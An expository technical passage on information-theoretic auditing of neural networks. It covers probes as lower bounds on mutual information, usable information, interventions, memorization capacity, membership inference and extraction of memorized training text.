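A yes-or-no attribute that splits evenly has an entropy of 1 bit. If a probe predicts it with a loss of 0.6 bits, the representation carries at least 0.4 bits about it. A worse probe with a loss of 0.9 bits would show only that the representation carries at least 0.1 bits, which is consistent with the first result. If the 0.6 is in nats, the loss is 0.87 bits and the lower bound is only 0.13 bits.

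Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the bound to BERT, a language model. The parts of speech in their English text had an entropy of 3.61 bits per word, and a probe predicted them from BERT's representations with a loss of 0.23 bits per word. The representations therefore carried at least about 3.38 bits per word about part of speech.

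The auditor has to measure the loss on cases not used to train or choose the probe. A large probe can memorise its training labels and reach a loss near zero on them even if the representation is pure noise. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate, chose the best on one set of data and reported its loss on another. If the same patient appears in both the training and test data, the probe may learn to identify the patient instead of the attribute, so all of a patient's records should go on the same side of the split.

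Accuracy is a poor substitute for the loss. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time about an evenly split attribute, but always gives its answer a probability of 0.999. Each mistake has a loss of about 10 bits, so the average loss is 0.998 bits and the lower bound on mutual information is almost zero. Lowering the stated probability to 0.9 changes none of the answers but cuts the average loss to 0.469 bits, which raises the bound to 0.531 bits. With 2,500 test cases, the sampling error in that bound is about 0.04 bits either way.

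### What a failed probe leaves open

If the loss is no lower than H(Y), the bound shows only that the mutual information is at least zero, which is true of any two variables. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) gives three possible explanations: the representation may lack the signal, the probe may be too weak to read it, or there may be too few samples to reveal it.

A weak probe can miss an attribute that is fully present. Suppose, in another example of the XOR pattern, that two neurons always have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men, and each is positive half of the time for both sexes. Together they determine the person's sex, so they carry 1 bit. But a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, cannot reliably tell the sexes apart.

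The same problem affects attempts to remove protected attributes, such as race, gender and age, from a representation. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) studied networks that classify tweets. Probes trained on the representations of ordinary networks predicted the author's race with 64.5% accuracy, gender with 60.1% and age with 59.4%, against 50% for guessing. By Fano's inequality, the result for race means the representation carries at least 0.06 bits of information about race. The researchers then trained the networks against an adversary, a probe that tries to predict the attribute while the network adjusts its representation to prevent this. The adversary's accuracy ended up close to chance, but new probes trained afterwards on the finished representations still predicted the attributes better than chance. The adversary had been learning from a representation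 that kept changing, so its failure showed only that one particular probe could not predict the attribute at that moment.

To find out whether the sample is too small, an auditor can plant a signal of known strength in the representations and see whether the probe detects it. Su and Zhang did this when testing whether a network's representations of drone videos carried the drone's speed towards or away from the camera. The highest correlation they observed was 0.080, but they calculated that their test could reliably detect only correlations of at least 0.599, so it could not rule out a moderately strong signal. The probe also found planted signals that lay along the directions it used but missed those at right angles to them, so the detection limit depended on the signal's direction.

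Proving that a representation does not carry an attribute requires an upper bound on the mutual information between them, which a probe cannot supply. The data processing inequality may provide one. If the input carries at most 0.02 bits about the attribute, then every representation the network computes from that input alone also carries at most 0.02 bits.

### The dispute over probe strength

A strong probe can find signals that a weak one misses, but some researchers worry that its success says more about the probe than about the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Selectivity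 is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. For the first layer of ELMo, another early language model, the results in per cent were:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang concluded that the large probe's extra 0.1 points may reflect its capacity to memorise. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher there, at 31.4 points.

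Pimentel and colleagues argue instead that an auditor who wants to know the mutual information should use the strongest probe available, because every probe gives a lower bound on it and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest. They see no difference between learning the task and finding the information. They also point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table of words, so choosing probes for selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

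Pimentel and colleagues also argue that mutual information cannot show that training taught a network any grammar. By the data processing inequality, a representation of a sentence cannot hold more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. BERT's representation cannot hold less either, because BERT gives practically every sentence its own set of activations. The mutual information is therefore the same before and after the network processes the sentence, as it would be for most networks with random weights. The researchers accept that a network may make the information easier to extract, but they do not define "ease of extraction."

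They also measured how much information BERT's representations add to those of fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. For parts of speech, the gain was 0.16 bits in English, but in six of the 11 languages it was zero or negative, down to −0.13 bits in Turkish. The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's representation of a word also identifies the word. Even their strongest probes therefore had errors as large as many of the measured effects.

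Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction, noting that a low loss can come from an informative representation or from a probe that closely fits the true probabilities. This ambiguity matters when comparing representations, but it doesn't weaken the lower bound, because even a perfect fit cannot bring the expected loss below H(Y|T).

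Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and comparisons like the one with fastText have nearly the same error, so either can be used. But their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. The original control task violates this assumption, because a representation that identifies the word also determines its random label. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because correlations were just as low when they kept the same criterion and switched between accuracy and loss.

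*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on the real task and a control task, was misleading. Its probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one, giving it the lowest selectivity in the comparison. The paper's other tests suggested the opposite. It attributes the contradiction to the assumption that random labels must be absent from the representation.

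*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) directly measures how hard an attribute is to extract from a representation. In one version, a sender transmits the labels to someone who already has the representations, encoding each batch of labels with a probe trained on the earlier batches. The message is shorter when the representation lets the probe learn from few examples. Suppose there are 10,000 evenly split labels, and the loss falls from 1 bit per label to 0.1 after 100 examples with one representation and after 5,000 with another. The messages take about 1,090 and 5,500 bits, although both probes reach the same final loss.

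An auditor can choose a probe by considering who or what might read the representation. If the concern is a capable attacker, the strongest probe is the right choice, and its ability to memorize training examples is not a problem as long as it also works on people outside the training data. If the concern is what the network's next layer can pick up, a linear probe is more relevant, because that layer usually starts by computing weighted sums of the activations.

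### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the reader part of the definition. Let V be the set of predictors that the reader can use, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f takes an input x and gives a probability to every value of Y. The smallest average loss that the reader can achieve is

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of log₂(1/f[x](y))

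H_V(Y) is the same minimum when the predictor receives no input. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The predictors in V must be able to ignore the input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. For a yes-or-no attribute and a set of linear probes that can output any fixed probability, H_V(Y) equals H(Y). H(Y) minus a probe's loss on new cases is then a lower bound on both the information linear probes can use and the mutual information.

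Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted text. Suppose someone uses RSA, a standard method whose encryption key is public, to encrypt messages that reveal something about their senders' plans. With unlimited computing power, anyone could work out the plain text from the encrypted text, so both have the same mutual information with the plans. But if V is a set of ordinary text classifiers, the usable information in the encrypted text is close to zero, and decrypting the messages raises it.

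Usable information can violate the data processing inequality. Decryption raises it by doing a step that no predictor in V can do. The two neurons that jointly encode a person's sex are a smaller example. A linear probe can use 0 bits from them. If the next layer multiplies their activations, the sign of the product gives the person's sex, and a linear probe can use the full bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations that encode a label in a highly nonlinear form.

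Usable information is also asymmetric. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard, so the primes contain much more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes. As *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, the figure for a single case can be negative, which means the predictor would have done better without the input. For example, if the base rate is 50% and a probe assigns a 10% probability to a person's actual sex, it scores −2.32 bits for that person.

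Restricting the set of predictors also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues prove that for suitably limited sets, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N with N samples, even when the data have many dimensions. However, the resulting estimate applies only to the stated set. Finding that linear probes can use 0.02 bits gives much weaker assurance than finding that the layer contains 0.02 bits, so a report has to make clear which the auditor tested.

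### Information beyond a baseline

Often the auditor wants to know what a representation reveals about an attribute to someone who already has other information B, such as the customer's file. Training one probe on B and another on the representation, then subtracting their scores, gives the wrong answer when the two sources contain different information about the attribute. If B and the representation are like the two noisy copies of a fair bit in the chain-rule example, each reveals 0.531 bits, so the difference is 0, but the representation adds 0.211 bits for someone who has B.

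*Conditional probing* (2021) gives the second probe both sources:

I_V(T→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,T)

The auditor trains two probes of the same design. The first receives B and a list of zeros in place of the representation, and the second receives B and the representation itself. Information in the representation that is also in B gives the second probe no advantage over the first, because both probes receive B.

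In an invented example, an auditor tests a layer of a lending model for the applicant's sex, which splits evenly. The baseline is the applicant's income and occupation. The losses on new applicants, in bits, are:

| Input to the probe | Linear probe | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Income and occupation | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Layer | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.82 | 0.60 |

The larger network's score shows that the layer carries at least 0.35 bits about sex, though the linear probe recovers only 0.10 bits. For someone who already knows income and occupation, the layer adds 0.06 bits with a linear probe and 0.25 bits with the larger network. Subtracting the scores of the separate linear probes would give −0.02 bits, which wrongly suggests that the layer adds nothing. The 0.06 and 0.25 figures are estimates of the conditional mutual information, not lower bounds on it, because a poor baseline probe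 makes them too high.

A weak baseline can make an unremarkable probe look impressive. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) trained a language model to avoid five ingredients when writing recipes, then probed whether its activations showed which ones it would leave out. The best probe was 83.8% accurate, 18.8 points better than always giving the most common answer across all ingredients. But the model left out heavy cream in 94% of cases and garlic in only 19%, so a predictor based only on how often each ingredient was left out would score 77.4%, which reduces the probe's advantage to 6.4 points.

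Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reads every probe score against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well a stated set of simple inputs predicts the attribute, and the ceiling is how well the full input does:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small networks that combine the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies correctly, a network has to infer how much the true effects differ between them. The probe predicted the studies' total weight from the representation, the floor used only their reported error sizes, and the ceiling used everything the network saw. When the studies became noisier, the proportion of variance that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40, the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of the gap between floor and ceiling that the probe recovered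 went from 78% to 82%, so the loss of information was in the data. The probe's score alone would have made it look as if the representation had deteriorated, and so would conditional probing, because its gain over the floor fell by about half.

Garg then re-examined well-known probes of language models. One set, published by Chen, Wu and colleagues in 2024, predicts a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat. Those probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but a simple classifier that counted short runs of words in the conversation reached 92% to 98%. The conversations came from role-played users whose lines were meant to reveal the attribute, so Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user. Other claims held up better. Probes for whether a statement is true reached 97% accuracy when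 trained on statements about numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, where the text-based baseline did no better than chance.

The ceiling is unknown for most of these published probes, and Garg sets it to 1, which can only lower the share recovered. Whether the floor matters depends on the concern. If a user's activations leak to someone who doesn't have the conversation, an accuracy of 98% is the relevant figure, however well a word counter could have done. Someone who already has the conversation may learn nothing new from the activations.

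Researchers also still use control tasks, adapted to the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. Hidden states are the activations that a language model passes from layer to layer. States from earlier positions in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. On a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat the control by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

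### From hidden states to outputs

Information in a hidden state may never reach the output. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much of it does reach the output in three models that answer questions about images. They showed each model a scene of coloured objects and asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the scene contained a blue sphere. They then trained linear probes on the hidden states and on the logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next word.

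For one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the best hidden state identified the target's colour 85% of the time, where chance was 12%. A probe on the two logits for "yes" and "no" was 14% accurate, while one on roughly the 30 to 40 highest logits, about as many as the model has layers, was 84% accurate. If the eight colours are equally common, these accuracies imply at least 1.97 bits of information about colour in the hidden state, 0.001 in the two logits and 1.92 in the highest logits, out of a possible 3. An auditor who looked only at the yes-or-no answer would miss almost all of the leak.

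Part of the colour result is expected, because the question often names the colour. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore tested attributes that the question did not mention, and they could predict those from the logits too, though less accurately. When they simulated a service that shows users only the 20 highest logits, the accuracy for colour fell to between 37% and 48%, still well above chance. For the two tasks they checked, an attacker could beat chance with as few as 100 queries, and the gains levelled off at around 5,000 queries.

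*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) defines available information as the mutual information between the correct answer and the hidden state, and used information as that between the correct answer and the model's output. By the data processing inequality, used information cannot exceed available information. In the paper's main test, a prompt assigns a word to each of two keys, adds filler text and asks for the first key's word. With 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each stretch of filler, the small model Qwen2.5-3B ranked the right word highest among about 50 candidates in 25.5% of cases. When it chose a wrong candidate, a linear probe on the final hidden state still found the right one 74% of the time.

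The paper compares that with a 2% chance of guessing right, but this baseline is too low. The prompt contains both the right word and a competitor, so a probe that detected only which words were present would do much better than 2%. The paper also converts the accuracies into bits, estimating that the model uses at least 0.65 bits and that about 3.35 are available. It treats the second figure as a rough guide because the probe was applied only to cases where the model was wrong. The first figure is only a minimum, since a model that always swapped the two words would never be right, yet its outputs could carry all the information. To prove that information goes unused, an auditor should compute the mutual information between the right answers and the model's answers, then show that a probe recovers more on the same cases.

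In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested whether four models that take speech as input can use tone of voice. They used recordings in which the same words carry different intonations or emotions. One model, DeSTA2.5, had the full 1 bit of linearly usable information about whether a clip was a question or a statement. But it answered "statement" every time, so its answers used none of that information.

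The other results are a matter of degree. For each model and set of recordings, Peng and Nuchged compared the model's answers from the audio with its answers from a transcript alone and from a transcript with a written description of the tone. In seven of 11 combinations, the hidden states carried the distinction but the answers fell short of those given with the description. On one set of acted emotions, Qwen2.5-Omni's hidden states carried 1.56 of about 2 bits, but its answers achieved only 48% of the possible improvement. Shuffling the labels reduced the usable information to about zero, as expected. Some figures for intonation are very uncertain. One, 0.23 ± 0.28 bits, is compatible with no usable information.

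Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) prove in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that mutual information between a model's written reasoning and its output is necessary but not sufficient for a reader of the reasoning to predict a property of the output.

### What interventions add

Even when an attribute is in the hidden state and correlates with the output, the model may not be using it. In a simple example from Su and Zhang, a representation consists of two independent numbers, and the classifier uses only the second. A probe can read the first number perfectly, but changing it would never change the classifier's output. To test whether the model uses an attribute, an auditor has to change the activations and check whether the output changes.

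Peng and Nuchged changed models' hidden states in two ways. First, they took the average hidden state for one class, such as angry clips, subtracted the average for the opposite class, and added multiples of the difference to the hidden state while the model processed a clip. This moved the answers in the expected direction in all 18 combinations of model and contrast. For one model, the share of angry clips it labelled angry rose from 37% to 100%. Second, they used activation patching, which replaces a clip's hidden state with the state from a matching clip of the opposite class. The answers again shifted as expected.

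These results show that the signal can affect the answer, which a probe can't show. They don't show that the model used the signal before the intervention, because a large enough change may activate an otherwise inactive pathway. At high strengths, the edit also changed the model's labels for some clips from the opposite class, so it had biased the model towards one answer without restoring its ability to distinguish the classes. Patching is more realistic because it uses hidden states that the model itself produced.

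Patching can also help locate a failure. Karim and colleagues copied activations from successful runs into failed ones, one component at a time. In the three model families they tested, late attention layers, which bring in information from earlier in the text, tended to restore the right answer, while the late layers that process each position separately tended to corrupt it. They also repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens in the prompt. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers rose from 0 to 399 out of 400. They designed controls with sham or wrong repetitions but did not report the results, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the content from that of the repetition.

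In the lending example, the auditor could toss a coin for each application and push the layer's activations towards the average for men or for women. If the model then approves 60% of the applications pushed one way and 50% of those pushed the other, the edit has an effect, and the mutual information between the coin and the decision is 0.007 bits. The auditor should also report the 10-point difference, because 0.007 bits sounds negligible. Pushes of the same size in random directions would show how much of the difference has to do with sex. If the approval rates don't change, the model may still use the attribute, since the layer could carry it in a form that a push along one direction leaves intact, as the two neurons do.

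## Measuring what trained weights retain of their training data

A trained network keeps its weights, which may hold details of the records used in training. The mutual information between the training set X and the trained weights W, written I(X;W), measures how much the weights retain. It can't be zero for a useful model, because learning means taking information from the data. An auditor therefore has to separate general lessons, such as how English spelling works, from details of particular records, such as one customer's phone number.

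### The source and the sample

Let P be the source of the data, meaning the probability distribution that produces the training examples. Training has access to the source only through the examples, so the chain rule gives

I(X;W) = I(P;W) + I(X;W|P)

The first term measures how much the weights reveal about the source. The second measures how much they reveal about this particular training set to an observer who already knows the source perfectly. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) uses the second term to measure memorization. *How much can language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) calls the second term unintended memorization and the first generalization.

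Suppose a coin is one of two equally likely kinds, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the training set is three tosses of that coin. A model that stores only the majority result holds 1 bit about the tosses, of which 0.82 bits are about which kind of coin it is and 0.18 bits are about these particular tosses. A model that stores all three tosses holds 2.27 bits, of which 0.86 are about the kind of coin and 1.41 are about the particular tosses. Storing every toss more than doubles the total, but nearly all of the added information is about the particular tosses.

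Brown and colleagues prove that some tasks require memorization. In one of their tasks, the examples fall into many small groups, each with some fixed features and the rest random. A learner that has seen only one member of a group can't tell which features are fixed, so it has to keep them all to recognise the next member. If each example has 1,000 yes-or-no features and the group fixes half of them, about 500 of the bits the learner keeps are irrelevant details of that one example. Any learner with close to the best possible accuracy on this task must retain a number of such bits proportional to the size of the whole training set.

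The proof assumes that the groups are independent, which is a big simplification for text or images. It also assumes that the learner isn't given the source in advance. A learner that was could ignore the data and output the best classifier without memorizing anything. With many examples of each group, a learner can identify which features matter and discard the others.

### One model and one dataset

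Both terms are averages over the training sets that the source might have produced. An auditor usually has only one training set and one trained model, and a fixed training set has zero entropy. The auditor can instead replace entropy with description length, the number of bits needed to write down a particular record. If having the model reduces the number of bits needed, the reduction is the amount of information the model retains about that record.

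No general procedure can find the shortest description, but any model that gives the record a probability p supplies a code of about log₂(1/p) bits. Morris and colleagues compare the trained model's code with that of a reference model, which stands in for knowledge of the source:

memorization of x ≈ log₂(1/q(x)) − the smaller of log₂(1/q(x)) and log₂(1/p(x))

Here q(x) and p(x) are the probabilities that the reference model and the trained model, respectively, assign to the record. Someone who has both models can use whichever gives the shorter code, so the result is the number of bits the trained model saves, or zero if it saves none.

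The choice of reference can change the answer completely. In an invented example, a customer record of 50 tokens costs 30 bits under the audited model:

| Reference model | Cost under the reference (bits) | Apparent memorization (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds for each of 50,000 tokens | 780 | 750 |
| General language model | 200 | 170 |
| Model trained on similar records but not this one | 90 | 60 |
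| Model trained on data that included this record | 35 | 5 |

Knowledge of English looks like memorization when measured against the first reference, and knowledge of the company's record format does when measured against the second. The last reference hides the memorization because it has memorized the record too. A large public model may have the same problem, since the auditor often can't find out what was in its training data. The safest choice is a model of the same design trained on other records from the same source. Even this model only approximates P, and if it is worse than the audited model, ordinary records will look memorized.

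The formula is also biased upward because it never goes below zero. Suppose that for records neither model has seen, the difference between the two code lengths averages zero with a standard deviation of 5 bits. Replacing the negative differences with zero gives an average of about 2 bits per record, or 2 million bits over a million records, although the model retains nothing about any of them. The auditor should therefore run the same calculation on unseen records from the same source and subtract the result. The corrected figure is an estimate, not a bound, because both code lengths may be much longer than the shortest possible descriptions.

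### The capacity of the weights

Morris and colleagues avoided the problem of choosing a reference by training models on random strings, which contain nothing general to learn. Anything the model retains is therefore memorization, and the correct reference gives every token equal probability. For example, a string of 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, has an entropy of 704 bits. If a trained model can encode the string in 4 bits, the model has retained 700 bits of information about it.

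A model can memorize every string in a small dataset. As the dataset grows, the total number of bits the model retains levels off at a maximum, which is its measured capacity. Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of language models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a million parameters could therefore hold about 5,100 of the 704-bit strings. If it were trained on 50,000 strings, it would still retain 3.6 million bits, or about 72 bits per string.

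Doubling the storage for each parameter from 16 bits (half precision) to 32 bits (full precision) raised the average capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The figure, like a probe's result, is a lower bound on the information in the weights. Someone who read the weights directly might find more, and another training method might store more in the same number of parameters.

On real text, memorization of individual examples again rose with dataset size until it filled the models' capacity. As the dataset grew further, memorization fell and the models began to generalize, probably because storing a pattern common to many texts saves bits on all of them and so uses limited capacity better than storing a detail of one text.

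At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues put 15 trillion training tokens at roughly 7 terabytes, about 1,900 times the model's capacity. Their estimate of the data's size seems too low, since it allows less than 4 bits per token. At two bytes per token, the data would occupy 30 terabytes, about 8,300 times the model's capacity. At either size, the model can't contain a copy of most of its training data.

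But 3.6 gigabytes could hold roughly 100,000 books the length of *The Great Gatsby* if the model stored nothing else. This assumes that English compresses to about 1 bit per character under a good language model, so a book of about 271,000 characters takes up 34 kilobytes.

### Why other studies find lower capacities

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, counted facts instead of strings. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained models on short biographies of them. The number of possible values for each attribute determines its entropy, so a birth date, with 67,200 possibilities, has about 16 bits. The five attributes total about 47 bits per person, and the name adds a few more.

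After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore learn the details of a little under 4 million people. After only 100 exposures, the models stored 1 bit per parameter. Compressing the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but compressing them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) got an even lower figure, 0.785 bits per parameter. They trained very small networks on random inputs with random labels and counted only the information the networks retained about the labels.

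| Study | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, full precision | 3.83 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, half precision | 3.51 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts about people, 1,000 exposures each | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts about people, 100 exposures each | 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. A model trained on random strings only has to memorize them. In the biographies, most sentences were worded differently each time, so the model had to learn the language as well as the facts, but only the facts counted toward the figure. It also had to store the facts in a form that later training could turn into answers to questions.

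Song and Ye trained networks with only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters for at most 5,000 passes through the data. They used strong weight decay and dropout, which disabled a random 20% of certain activations at each step. Both techniques make memorization harder. Song and Ye describe their result as the storage achieved under these conditions, not as the most such networks could hold.

An auditor shouldn't estimate how much a model has memorized by multiplying its parameter count by 3.6. Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed the biographies with seven times as much useless text. At 100 exposures, the models stored 20 times fewer bits of useful knowledge. Putting a special marker in front of each useful text reduced the drop to a factor of 2. How much a model retains of a set of records therefore depends on how often they appear, what other text is in the training data and how the records are labelled.

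### Inferring a model's size from its knowledge

If knowledge takes up parameters, a test of knowledge might reveal how many parameters a model has, which many companies keep secret. Li (2026) tried this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* with 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as the year an obscure museum opened. Li fitted a straight line to the accuracy of 93 models of known size against the logarithm of their size. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to accuracy.

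The line fits well, with an R² of 0.91, but it gives only rough estimates of model size. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The slope is shallow, so a 5-point increase in accuracy doubles the estimate.

The first version estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026) and found two serious problems. The scoring deducted points for wrong answers, but the code raised any negative score for a group of questions to zero, although the paper said it didn't. This helped small models most and flattened the line relating score to model size, so high scores translated into enormous size estimates. Also, 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers.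 Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan took this as a sign that the method is unreliable, not as the model's true size.

Li accepted the criticism and conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 questions and reports its estimates as ranges. Refusals remain a problem because the method scores a refusal the same as a lack of knowledge. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, probably because the later version refuses more often.

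The capacity argument supports these estimates less than it seems to. A founding year takes about 9 bits, so the answers to all 1,400 questions would take about 12,600 bits, which a few thousand parameters can hold. The estimates come from the fitted line, which assumes that the questions are a fair sample of what a model knows and that closed models learned their facts under conditions similar to those for open models. Allen-Zhu and Li's results on exposure give a reason to doubt the second assumption. A model that saw rare facts more often during training would look larger than it is.

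### Detecting whether a record was in the training set

In a membership inference attack, someone who has a record tries to find out whether a model trained on it. The answer carries at most 1 bit of information, but it can matter a great deal if, for instance, all the training records come from patients with one disease. The simplest attack checks whether the model's loss on the record is low, but some records are easy to predict even for a model that didn't train on them.

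Morris and colleagues fitted scaling laws that predict the success of loss-based attacks from the model's capacity and the size of its training set. The attacks work well when the training set is small enough to fit within the model's capacity. Modern language models train on far more data than they could hold, so the predicted success for an average record is close to chance.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a stronger attack in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They drew random halves of a fixed pool of web texts and trained a reference model on each half, so each text was in the training data of about half the models. The attack compares the target model's loss on a text with the losses of reference models that were trained on it and of those that weren't. The reference models recreate the distribution over training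 sets that an auditor with a single model lacks, but training them takes a lot of compute. Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 models with up to 1 billion parameters.

The attack's AUC is the probability that it gives a random member of the training set a higher score than a random non-member. Random guessing would give 0.5. For models trained once through a dataset of the usual size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It did not rise consistently with model size. The highest value was for the model with 85 million parameters, while the model with about 1 billion had an AUC of only 0.553. Repeating the training data mattered more than model size. When a model with 44 million parameters went through half as much data twice, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

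One of the models tested had 140 million parameters and was trained on 7 million texts. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store an average of 72 bits per text, but the membership attack's AUC was 0.683. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, a text's score gives about 0.08 bits of information about whether it was in the training data. Either the weights use nearly all their capacity for general patterns, or the attack misses much of what they retain.

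The attack still beat chance where weaker ones often fail. A failed attack, like a failed probe, shows only that this attack didn't work. An apparent success can also mislead. Some earlier evaluations reported an AUC of about 0.8, but their non-members were texts from after the model's training cutoff. An attack can separate such texts from older ones by topic or wording without detecting membership, so the auditor should assign records to the two groups at random.

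### A bound on overfitting

Information about the training set also limits how much a model can overfit. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that for n independent training examples and a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of wrong answers,

average gap between test and training loss ≤ √[ I(X;W) / (2n) ]

with the information in nats. In bits, the right-hand side is 0.59 √(I(X;W)/n).

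The proof compares weights trained on X, whose average loss on X is the training loss, with weights independent of X, whose average loss on X is the test loss. As in Pinsker's inequality, the mutual information limits how much any average can differ between the two cases. Averaging the loss over n independent examples reduces its random variation, which is why n appears in the denominator.

Suppose a classifier trains on 50,000 images and its weights retain 1,000 bits about them. The average gap is then at most 8.3 percentage points. To guarantee an average gap of no more than 5 points, the auditor would have to show that the weights retain at most 361 bits, or 0.007 bits per image. A network with a million parameters could retain millions of bits, in which case the bound would exceed 100%.

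For large language models, which have far more data than capacity, the bound depends heavily on what counts as an independent example. If the model with 8 billion parameters retained its full 28.8 billion bits, and each of the 15 trillion tokens counted as an independent example, the gap in next-token accuracy would be at most 2.6 points. But tokens in the same document are not independent. If each example is instead a document of 1,000 tokens, n is 15 billion and the limit is 82 points, which is too loose to be useful. Both limits also assume that a model can retain at most 3.6 bits per parameter, which nobody has proved.

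For deterministic training on continuous data, the bound can be infinite, as *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (2023) points out. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, solved this problem by using the information between the weights and each training example separately:

average gap ≤ average over examples of 0.59 √I(W;Zᵢ)

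where Zᵢ is the i-th example. Suppose the "model" is just the average of 100 independent Gaussian numbers. The numbers determine it exactly, so it shares infinitely many bits with the whole set. Its correlation with any single number is only 0.1, however, which amounts to 0.007 bits.

The bounds guarantee a small gap when the weights retain little information, but the gap can also be small when the weights retain a lot. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by looking up the most similar training examples, stores its entire training set and can still do well on new cases.

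### Protecting an individual record

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured what 14 models retained of 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which means the model can encode the continuation in 10 bits or fewer. A model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would produce the whole continuation about 0.5% of the time, slightly above the threshold.

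Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it reproduced nearly the whole text. At 1 bit per character, a novel of 500,000 characters would take up about two millionths of that model's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter. An average over the training data can hide rare disclosures in any system, and it would not reveal the memorization of a single novel.

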